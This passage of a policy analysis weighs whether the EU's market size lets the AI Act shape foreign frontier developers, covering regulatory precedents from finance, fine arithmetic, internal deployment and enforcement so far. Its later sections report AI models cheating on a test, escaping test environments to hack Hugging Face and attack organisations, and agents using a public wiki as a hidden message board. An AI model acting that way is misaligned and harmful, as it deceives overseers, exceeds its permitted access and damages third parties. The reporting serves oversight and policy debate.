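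Under the current decision, EU firms can keep clearing in London until the end of June 2028. ESMA plans a full assessment of the account rule in 2027. Risk.net reported in *Esma still open to minimum thresholds for onshore clearing* that the supervisor would not rule out a fixed minimum share for clearing inside the EU. That would be a much stronger measure, and the EU's own banks would bear the cost first. Clearing houses have resisted even a lighter step. In October 2026, their trade association asked ESMA to drop its plan for annual reports on clearing outside the EU (Srinivasan, 2026, *CCP Global urges ESMA to scrap annual third-country clearing reports*).

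### Market size and regulatory capacity

American regulators sharply rejected European capital standards for securities firms in the early 1990s, but the EU got its way with the SEC in 2004. It gained this influence even though its market had become smaller relative to the American one. Bach and Newman show that American stock markets were less than twice the size of the main European ones in 1991, and nearly two and a half times their size by the end of the decade.

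They attribute the change to regulatory capacity, which they say requires expertise, clear lines of authority, and legal power to punish. A regulator needs all three, so one with expert staff but no power to punish has no capacity. In the 1980s several European countries had no independent securities regulator. By 1994 every member state had one, and over the next decade the member states built a common body that could coordinate demands and back them with the threat of exclusion from the market.

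Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose American firms would lose $100 million if the EU shut them out, and changing American rules would cost them $20 million. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that the EU will act, their expected loss is $10 million and they will resist the change. If they think the chance is 50 percent, their expected loss is $50 million and they will ask their own regulator to change the rules. Market size determines how much the firms would lose, while regulatory capacity affects how likely they think the EU is to act.

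Data privacy is Bach and Newman's other main case, and it supports their argument well. By one estimate, Americans bought over five times as much online as Europeans in 2000. But the EU had experienced privacy regulators who could block data transfers, while the United States had no equivalent agency. Nearly thirty countries adopted rules like the EU's. In the later dispute over airline passengers' records, American border officials could stop flights from landing, and the EU made most of the concessions.

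The investment bank and accounting cases also fit the theory, although Bach and Newman were writing in 2005, before the SEC's programme ended. *Gamblers and Merchants* (Hebert 2021) adds evidence from derivatives. The EU gained authority over those markets after 2008, although about two-thirds of trading took place in London or New York, and Hebert finds only limited support for explanations based on market power. The EU's authority is less surprising given that London's trading was under EU law at the time.

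Euro clearing is harder for the theory to explain. The EU has far more capacity than it had in 2004, including a specialist supervisor, detailed data and the legal power to end access, yet most of the business has stayed in London. Part of the problem may be that authority is still divided among national regulators. *Euronext, LCH back Esma as exchange super-regulator* (Bartholomew, 2026) reports complaints from exchange officials about fragmented supervision, though some of them do not want a single supervisor either. But a better organised ESMA would face the same difficulty, because exclusion would be costly for the EU itself. The percentage in the numerical example depends on this cost, which for clearing is so high that few people in London expect the Commission to act suddenly.

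### Firms with business on both sides

Quaglia starts with the structure of the financial industry. Studies of financial ties between countries show a network with two hubs, the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain. Most large firms do business in both. When American and European rules conflict, the same firms suffer on both sides of the Atlantic, so they have both a reason to lobby the two governments for a settlement and the contacts to do so.

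Derivatives rules gave them a particularly good reason. After the crisis, both the United States and the EU required dealers to put many derivatives through a clearing house, and both claimed authority over some trades abroad. But a trade can go through only one clearing house. If American law required a clearing house that the EU did not recognise, a French bank and an American bank might have had no legal way to trade those derivatives with each other.

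According to Quaglia, ISDA and seven other associations wrote jointly to both sides, and industry groups sued the American derivatives regulator. In July 2013 the two sides reached a compromise to rely more on each other's rules. In March 2016 they formally accepted each other's supervision of clearing houses, which let clearing houses on each side serve customers on the other while mainly following their home rules.

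The same thing happened when an American rule affected EU banks. The Volcker rule stopped banks from trading on their own account, and its first draft would have affected foreign banks' trading abroad. European governments and banks objected together. The final version of December 2013 exempted foreign banks' trades made entirely outside the United States.

Quaglia's account explains the softer terms for American hedge funds better than Bach and Newman's does, and it fits the repeated extensions for London, which the finance industry had asked for. It also adds to the story of 2004, when American firms took the EU's demand to their own regulator. The effect of lobbying by itself is harder to judge. In all three of Quaglia's disputes, the industry lobbied hard and the governments compromised, but the governments also had their own reasons not to cut off each other's markets.

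### How far does the precedent reach?

| Case | Who changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banks, 2002–2008 | The SEC, as home regulator | American officials still decided how strict to be |
| Accounting, 2002–2007 | The SEC, as host to European companies | Rules for American companies |
| Hedge funds, 2009–2011 | Managers in the EU, and foreign ones selling there | American regulation of hedge funds |
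| Derivatives rules, 2012–2016 | Regulators on both sides | Each side's main rules for its own clearing houses |
| Euro clearing, since 2020 | Mostly smaller EU customers | Britain's control of the clearing houses, and most of the business |

The threat of losing access to the EU market moved a home regulator when the EU could plausibly carry it out, the home state's own firms wanted their regulator to give way, and the regulator gave up little by doing so. In 2004, the SEC could meet the EU's demand with a voluntary programme that the banks liked. The draft hedge fund directive would have required more than the SEC thought it could deliver. The EU softened the terms but then delayed the American passport, so American firms still had to satisfy each European country's conditions themselves.

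Clearing did not move because EU customers could not get the same service at the same price elsewhere. They had an alternative in Frankfurt, but it was worse for many of their trades. An importing government's threat is weak when carrying it out would take away something its own firms need.

Equivalence would also be harder to apply to AI because no American federal agency has general authority to order tests of a frontier model, which leaves the Commission little to declare equivalent. Finance rarely had this problem. The EU could ask the SEC to extend its supervision to a few more companies because the SEC already had inspectors and decades of enforcement experience. If the EU wants American developers to test their models, it has to impose that duty on the companies directly.

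## Can the EU's market size substitute for having the developers?

The EU's market size can only partly substitute for having the developers. The EU can make developers test, document and repair the models they sell to Europeans, as long as this costs them less than they earn there. It can't make anyone supply a model, and the law is unclear on how far it can regulate models that developers use only in-house. Its rules' effect on the models people get outside the EU depends mostly on how easily developers can give Europeans a separate version, and some of the rules make that easy.

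### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies follow EU rules in places where no law obliges them to. Bradford's explanation has five conditions:

- **Market size.** The EU market is valuable enough that firms would rather follow its rules than leave.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU has the expertise and legal powers to enforce what it writes.
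- **Strict rules.** The EU's rule is tougher than the others a firm faces, so a firm that meets it usually meets the others too.
- **Customers who cannot move.** The rule protects people who stay in Europe. A rule on capital is weaker, because investors can take their money elsewhere.
- **Products too costly to split by region.** It is cheaper to sell one version everywhere than a European version and another for the rest of the world.

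If a firm can cheaply treat the EU market separately, it can comply there and leave its practices elsewhere unchanged, however well the EU meets the other conditions.

Siegmann and Anderljung adapted this list for AI. They added a condition that firms be multinationals, since a company that sells only in Europe can't spread a rule to other markets. They also replaced the question of whether customers can move with a broader one about demand. If compliance makes a product more expensive or worse and many customers stop buying it, the EU market shrinks and firms have less reason to stay.

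### What the 2022 forecast got right

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They thought parts of the EU's rules would probably spread de facto and de jure, and that this Brussels effect would be stronger than any "Washington effect" or "Beijing effect".

Most of the forecast was about "high-risk" systems, estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. It predicted that medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology would follow EU rules worldwide. The prediction was less confident for credit scoring and government systems, which developers often build for one country.

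The Commission's draft had no special duties for what are now called frontier models, but Siegmann and Anderljung noted that lawmakers might add some. The final AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, a category that includes frontier models. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken them before they took effect.

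The forecast was also right that the US government would not pass a stricter law than the EU's. But California's statute is clearer on at least one point, because it expressly covers internal use, which the AI Act does not explicitly mention.

### Size, capacity, strictness and customers

Europe is a large market for frontier developers, though they rarely say how large. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue from customers outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's share prospectus. The EU's share must be smaller, because that third also includes Britain, Japan, India and every other foreign country.

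The same item reports that about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. Amazon and Google both have data centres and thousands of staff in Europe, so a developer in a dispute with the Commission could not quietly keep selling to Europeans through them.

The EU's capacity is harder to judge. The EU has a specialist supervisor (the AI Office) and the legal power to fine. Chatham House doubts that this is enough. It says the EU has allocated €1 billion for implementing and enforcing the AI Act, while the largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026. It also argues that regulators generally lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models themselves, so they depend on what developers report.

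The comparison with industry investment overstates the problem, because most of that $527 billion pays for data centres and a regulator does not need to own what it inspects. The EU's dependence on developers' own reports is more serious. In finance, a regulator with expert staff but no power to punish had little influence abroad. The EU can punish AI developers, but relying on their reports means it may not always know when it should.

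The EU's rules are stricter than American ones in most respects. California lets each developer decide in its own plan how much risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, goes further. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that developers that sign the code agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks (roughly, dangers on a very large scale) are acceptable. The developer makes that judgement first, which makes the rule much weaker. The US government's June order against Anthropic was harsher than anything the EU has done to a frontier developer, but it gave other companies no rule to follow.

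European customers, such as a hospital in Lyon, mostly can't relocate to get a better chatbot, but they can change supplier. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-market research firm Sacra, says that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out.

An EU threat against one developer is much more credible than a threat against all of them. Europeans could replace Anthropic with OpenAI within days, but losing access to every developer would hurt the EU's own firms. That is also why Brussels has never shut EU banks out of London's clearing houses. And if compliance made the American models noticeably worse, some customers would download a Chinese open-weight model and run it themselves, and the EU has trouble enforcing rules on the developers of such models. European businesses already choose cheaper Chinese models for many tasks, according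 to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

### Can a developer split a model by region?

Developers have repeatedly given Europeans less than Americans, or given it to them later:

- Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, withholds the right to use its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. They may still use products that others build with those models.
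- Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after the American launch. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.
- OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to Americans in December 2024 and to the EU at the end of February 2025. Britain, which has no AI Act, waited just as long.
- The EU got access to Anthropic's Mythos model about two months after a small group of American organisations, according to AI Frontiers, which blames Europe's slowness in negotiating early access.

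So companies can split their products by region, and doing so is easy for a feature or a launch date. But these cases provide little evidence about the effect of the AI Act's duties for frontier models. Those duties did not yet apply when Meta, Apple and OpenAI made their decisions, and Mythos was a restricted release for cybersecurity work, so most Americans could not use it either.

Online services routinely check where a user is or where a company pays its bills, so a provider can exclude the EU without shutting down elsewhere. Fable 5 was shut down worldwide, but the order behind that shutdown depended on users' nationality, which is much harder to check. The law firm Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the AI Act to write contracts that exclude use in the EU.

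How far an EU rule spreads beyond Europe therefore depends on what it requires. Pistillo notes that the Act and the Code require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. A developer that intends to sell in Europe therefore has to run those tests while it is still building the model, and it then has the results wherever it releases the model. If the results show that training must change, making a separate European model would involve what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", and the developer would have to maintain two products.

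A filter is much easier to confine to Europe, and reports to the AI Office don't reach other countries unless the developer publishes them. On this evidence, the EU has a better chance of spreading the testing itself than the fixes that follow from it.

Business customers make splitting less attractive than it would be on technical grounds alone. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year provide 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Many companies of that size have offices on several continents and will not want their engineers in Munich and Boston to use different models. That may be one reason Anthropic gave everyone the filter it built to satisfy the US government, although it could have offered some countries a version without it.

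### Working out the developer's choice

The maximum fine for a GPAI provider is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion. If the EU brings in 15 percent of that revenue, or $7.5 billion, the developer loses the profit on that amount by leaving. At a 20 percent profit margin, the lost profit is also $1.5 billion. Leaving costs more than the maximum fine only if the margin is above 20 percent.

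The developer's total revenue cancels out of this calculation. The break-even margin is the rate of the fine divided by the EU's share of revenue:

3% ÷ 15% = 20%

The 15 percent share is only an illustration. The break-even margin would rise to 30 percent if the EU's share were 10 percent, and fall to 9 percent if it were a third, the highest share consistent with Anthropic's 2025 figures.

According to Sacra, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 19 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 15 percent in the third. These figures exclude employees' share awards and some charitable gifts. With those included, the third-quarter margin was minus 3 percent. At a 15 percent margin, European sales of $7.5 billion would yield $1.1 billion in operating profit, so a developer in the example would rather leave than pay the full fine every year.

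But an average margin understates what a developer would lose by leaving the EU, because its costs would not fall in proportion to its revenue. It would still have to train its models and pay its researchers. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing, or 58 percent of its $17 billion in revenue. If leaving the EU cut computing costs in proportion to revenue and saved nothing else, the developer would lose 42 cents of profit for every dollar of European sales. In the example, that comes to about $3.1 billion, twice the fine.

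The loss could be even larger, because much of the computing bill is for training, which would not shrink, and much of the rest is already committed. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of a planned $518 billion in computing falls under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity.

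On the other hand, a developer that stopped serving Europeans could use those chips to serve customers elsewhere. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. While that shortage lasts, a developer could replace many of its lost European sales, so the EU's leverage is weaker than the revenue figures imply. The EU's leverage will be much stronger if the industry ever has more chips than it needs to serve its customers.

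### Adding the cost of compliance

A developer can also comply, and it will if that costs least. The table shows its most profitable choice if its European revenue is $7.5 billion, as in the earlier example, and the Commission imposes the maximum fine every year that it stays in the EU market and refuses to comply.

| Yearly cost of complying | 10% margin (EU profit $0.75bn) | 20% margin (EU profit $1.5bn) | 40% margin (EU profit $3bn) |
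|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2bn | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| $1bn | Leave | Comply | Comply |
| $2bn | Leave | Leave, or pay the fine | Pay the fine |

The top row is probably closest to the cost of testing and paperwork. Employing two hundred specialists at $1 million each per year, including pay and computing, would cost $0.2 billion. Only the cost beyond what a developer already spends counts, and a developer that already writes safety reports for California pays little more to write similar ones for Brussels.

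Costs in the lower rows would come from rules that hold back a product or make it worse. In the bottom right corner, the market is so profitable that the developer would rather pay a $1.5 billion fine every year than spend $2 billion complying. The power to take the model off the European market can change that, because the developer would then make $1 billion of profit if it complied and none if it didn't.

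Doubts about enforcement have a similar effect to a smaller fine. If the developer thinks it has only a 50 percent chance of being fined each year, the expected cost of refusing to comply falls to $0.75 billion. It would then refuse if complying cost $1 billion, even with a 40 percent margin.

The fine is also small relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue, because the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The maximum fine in late 2026 would be about $138 million, which is less than the company's average daily revenue in the third quarter. The maximum will rise to at least $1 billion in 2027, since Sacra puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. For now, a threat to remove its models from the market should worry Anthropic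 far more than a fine.

None of this makes the developer comply outside Europe. Suppose an EU rule requires a filter that annoys some users, and that applying it worldwide would lose the developer 2 percent of its $42.5 billion in sales outside Europe. At a 20 percent margin, that is $170 million in lost profit. The developer would apply the filter worldwide if maintaining a separate European version cost $300 million a year, but only in Europe if it cost $50 million.

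### A market cannot order supply

All of these calculations assume that the developer wants to sell and that its home state will let it. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the EU had no useful threat to make against Anthropic, because excluding a model from the EU market does not punish a developer that is not offering it there.

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. This was a request, because the AI Act sets conditions for selling a model but does not require developers to sell one.

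European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should build its own models. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models itself. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access to them through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

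AI Frontiers recommends both, and makes the best case for Röttger's half. Developers need computing power so badly that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. If Europe built data centres and leading developers came to rely on them, cutting Europe off would hurt American companies as well. According to the essay, Nvidia got permission to sell chips to China partly because China was such an important market.

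The EU's market size might work as a substitute slowly, through lobbying by developers, but it would not have helped on the evening of 12 June. About a third of Anthropic's revenue had come from abroad the year before, and the company still obeyed Washington within hours. European revenue gives a developer a reason to lobby Washington, but the developer doesn't make the decision. Contracts have the same weakness, since a company can hardly promise to break its home state's law. Trade threats at least target the government that made the decision, though they invite retaliation and have nothing to do with the AI Act.

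The EU's position may also weaken over time. AI Frontiers argues that the EU could bear the loss of Fable 5 because other models were good enough for most work and American models were not yet deeply embedded in European public services. As American models become more embedded, European sales will matter more to developers, but shutting a developer out will also hurt the EU more.

### Models that never go on sale

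A developer may keep its most capable model for its own staff. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the London-based AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and describes the use of such models to carry out AI research as one of the most consequential cases. Internal deployment may last only a few months. Pistillo, of Apollo, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. But a developer could also keep a model internal permanently, use it to build weaker products, and sell only those products in Europe.

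If a developer kept its strongest model for internal use, the EU would have less leverage, because the developer would have no European sales of that model to lose. But as long as the law covers internal models, the Commission could still punish the developer through the products it does sell.

The Act never says whether it covers internal use. Pistillo finds four possible routes in Article 2(1), which defines its scope:

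1. The Act applies to anyone "putting into service" an AI system in the EU, and defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". It makes no difference where the developer has its headquarters. A Californian company that gives an internal system to its engineers in Dublin would seem to qualify.
2. It applies to anyone placing an AI system on the EU market. This is the most awkward fit for a system that never leaves the company.
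3. It applies to "deployers", meaning organisations that use AI systems, if they are established or located in the EU. The Dublin office could count as one.
4. It applies to systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it. If an internal system in San Francisco writes software that then runs in Dublin, that might be enough.

All four routes concern AI *systems*, such as a finished assistant with its tools and interface. But the duties to test for systemic risk apply to GPAI *models*, and for models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market. Bringing an internal model under the Act therefore takes one more step.

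That step depends on Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act. Weil reads it, together with the Commission's guidance, as generally excluding models that a company uses only internally. But the company still counts as a provider if the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights. Freshfields, another law firm, likewise says that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal uses.

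Much then depends on what counts as "essential". A developer could sell its products without an internal model that drafts memos for the finance department. But it would struggle to call a model inessential if that model writes most of the code for the model on sale, generates the training data and checks the safety filters. The case for including developers' internal models therefore gets stronger as they rely more on AI to build AI.

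Developers have two further defences. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A developer could describe its internal model as a research tool. Pistillo thinks Article 2(6) covers only a model with no other purpose, and Article 2(8) no longer applies once the developer's staff start using the model in their work.

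That seems the better reading for a model that also does ordinary engineering on commercial products. The exception much more plausibly covers a model that only runs experiments, even though that model may be more dangerous. Pistillo treats the whole question as open.

Even if a court sided with the developers, EU officials would still have some information about internal models. Under the Code, a developer's report on a model it sells must describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An attentive official could infer that a stronger internal model exists and roughly what it does, but determining whether it is safe would require evidence stored on servers in California.

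### What would settle the argument?

Chatham House says the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Governments that might have copied the EU have turned to softer rules, other regional bodies or bilateral deals with Washington or Beijing, because they want investment and access to technology more than a comprehensive law. The EU has few frontier developers and makes few chips, so critics accuse it of regulating an industry in which it has no stake. It has also begun to put competitiveness ahead of safety, partly because it fears an American backlash. Most of the big developers accepted the Code, but Chatham House stresses that it is non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure.

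This is persuasive as an account of de jure diffusion. A defender could reply that it is still early. The EU's privacy rules took about a decade to reach the nearly thirty countries Bach and Newman counted, and the GPAI duties are little more than a year old.

The defenders have a stronger case on de facto diffusion, which requires no action from other governments. A developer that wants European customers has to look for systemic risks while it is still building a model, and everyone who later uses that model benefits from whatever the developer fixes in training. On this view, it matters less that the Code is non-binding, because the underlying duties in the Act are binding. Developers also need European revenue more every year to pay for the computing they have ordered.

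Developers might do most of what the AI Act and the Code of Practice require anyway. California requires safety plans, corporate customers ask for them, and several companies tested their models before either the Act or the Code existed. A published safety report that satisfies the EU is therefore weak evidence that market size can substitute for having the developers. A delayed European launch is also weak evidence that it can't, unless the developer delayed it because of the Act.

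A much better test would be whether developers apply an expensive fix worldwide when the EU demands it and no American authority does. Suppose the AI Office finds that a new model helps too readily with cyberattacks, and the developer retrains it. If customers outside the EU also get the retrained model, the EU's market size has had the same effect as an order from the developer's home state. If only EU customers get it, or if the developer withholds the model from the EU and sells the original everywhere else, the sceptics are right about frontier models, no matter how many companies have signed the Code.

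## What has the EU obtained from foreign AI developers so far?

By early December 2026, most of the large American developers had signed the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI had filed incident reports, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had answered formal questions about AI agents that broke out of their test environments. The EU had not fined any developer or taken any model off the market. It is hard to find a change in developers' behaviour outside Europe that the EU clearly caused.

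### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

The AI Act has two levels of duties for GPAI models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

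Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. These providers must also keep their models secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU rules probably cover the recent Claude models that fall below California's.

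The Act leaves many details unspecified, such as what a good risk assessment contains. Independent experts wrote the Code to fill these gaps, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. Two are for all providers: one on copyright and one on transparency, which includes a standard form for documenting a model. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

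Under the safety chapter, a developer writes down in advance how it will test its models and how much risk it will accept, then sends the AI Office a report on each model. The chapter also adds deadlines to the Act's vague duty to report incidents. For example, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a third of the time California usually allows.

A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. One that refuses has the same legal duties but must show compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

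### Who has signed?

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories and one partial one.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code: American companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer |
| Signed the whole Code: others | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias |
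| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai |

An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names. Eight small firms have since dropped off it and one has joined, but no frontier developer has left.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying it was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. xAI signed the safety chapter, which matters most for frontier models, but rejected other chapters as overreach.

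No major Chinese developer has signed the Code, so it covers American models much better than Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that gives its model away has less to gain from signing, because it may have few European sales to protect.

### The powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties of providers of GPAI models during the first year the duties applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use its powers against any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The table compares the four main powers, as listed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), with their use so far.

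| Article | What the Commission can do | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 companies, then more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 92 | Demand access to a model and evaluate it | No compulsory evaluation announced |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Mentioned publicly as a possibility |
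| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine announced |

The Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

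The Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue" with a company before ordering it to change or withdraw a model. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Anthropic's June negotiations with the US Commerce Department were similar, but nobody had published the procedure beforehand. In Europe, an implementing regulation has been in force since 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how a developer must provide access, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

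The EU's right to demand access is unusual. The US executive order of June makes early access voluntary, and California's law does not require it. On paper, therefore, the EU has a clearer legal right than the US government to examine an American model on sale in Europe. The EU's power to recall a model is of little use once the developer has published the weights.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. That date is consistent with an interview published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

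The Commission has confirmed that it sent requests to more than 30 companies, but Virkkunen used that figure for the questions about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

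Virkkunen would not name the companies in August. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). It is unclear whether either American company was among the August recipients.

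The Commission's requests to Chinese companies matter because no major Chinese developer has signed the Code, yet the Commission has treated these companies as subject to the Act. It has not said whether they replied.

### Questions about escaped agents

Two incidents in the summer gave the Commission more urgent questions to ask. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a test. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

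Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, lists the questions:

- How many incidents had there been?
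- Where in the EU had they had effects?
- How had the companies changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices?
- Were new frontier models becoming harder to monitor, as some reports suggested?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The replies are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether either company promised to change anything.

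The Commission has also received incident reports. On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed a report on it, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay and, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the agents for weeks.

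By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand it. The Commission's new powers may have made developers more willing to cooperate, but ENISA's access is not evidence that the Commission can compel a reluctant company.

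### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

The OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped while the companies were testing them, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases a test of whether the Act covers such incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

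Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports an unnamed Commission official's reply to Euronews. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during testing, but said that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

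That comparison is a good argument for giving a regulator this power, but it does not show that the Act already grants it. The Act mostly applies to companies that sell AI in the EU or use it there, and it is not obvious that an agent breaking into a server involves either activity.

The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell. One of the escaped models was Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI sold that model or a closely related one in Europe, it had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and the escape is evidence of how well it did so. Bloomberg's sources similarly argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, this approach works only if the developer has a product on sale.

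### Thirty-six evaluators

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, and Virkkunen has said that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The August requests went to more than 30 companies, so the office has little more than one safety specialist for each company. Most of those companies don't make models with systemic risk, but each of the few that do employs far more people to build and test its models than the EU has to check them.

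Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for stronger AI oversight. The report found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. That would be about four times the current safety staff.

The office can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also hire independent experts to evaluate a model. Most of the panel's members work in academia and advise the office part-time, so they can help it decide what to look for but can't replace inspectors who spend months on one developer.

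The AI Office still depends mainly on what developers declare. A small staff can read a safety report and notice a missing test, but if a developer has run a test badly or left out the worst results, the staff will usually need to repeat the test to find out. The Scientific Panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. The office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which could help because employees may know about problems that the office would not think to ask about.

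In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA asked EU leaders in an open letter to let the AI Office verify developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed. The signatories also asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. The staffing estimate also came from Pour Demain, so it and the letter are not independent evidence that the office is too weak. But the Commission's dependence on information requests supports the same conclusion.

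### Has the Commission held back?

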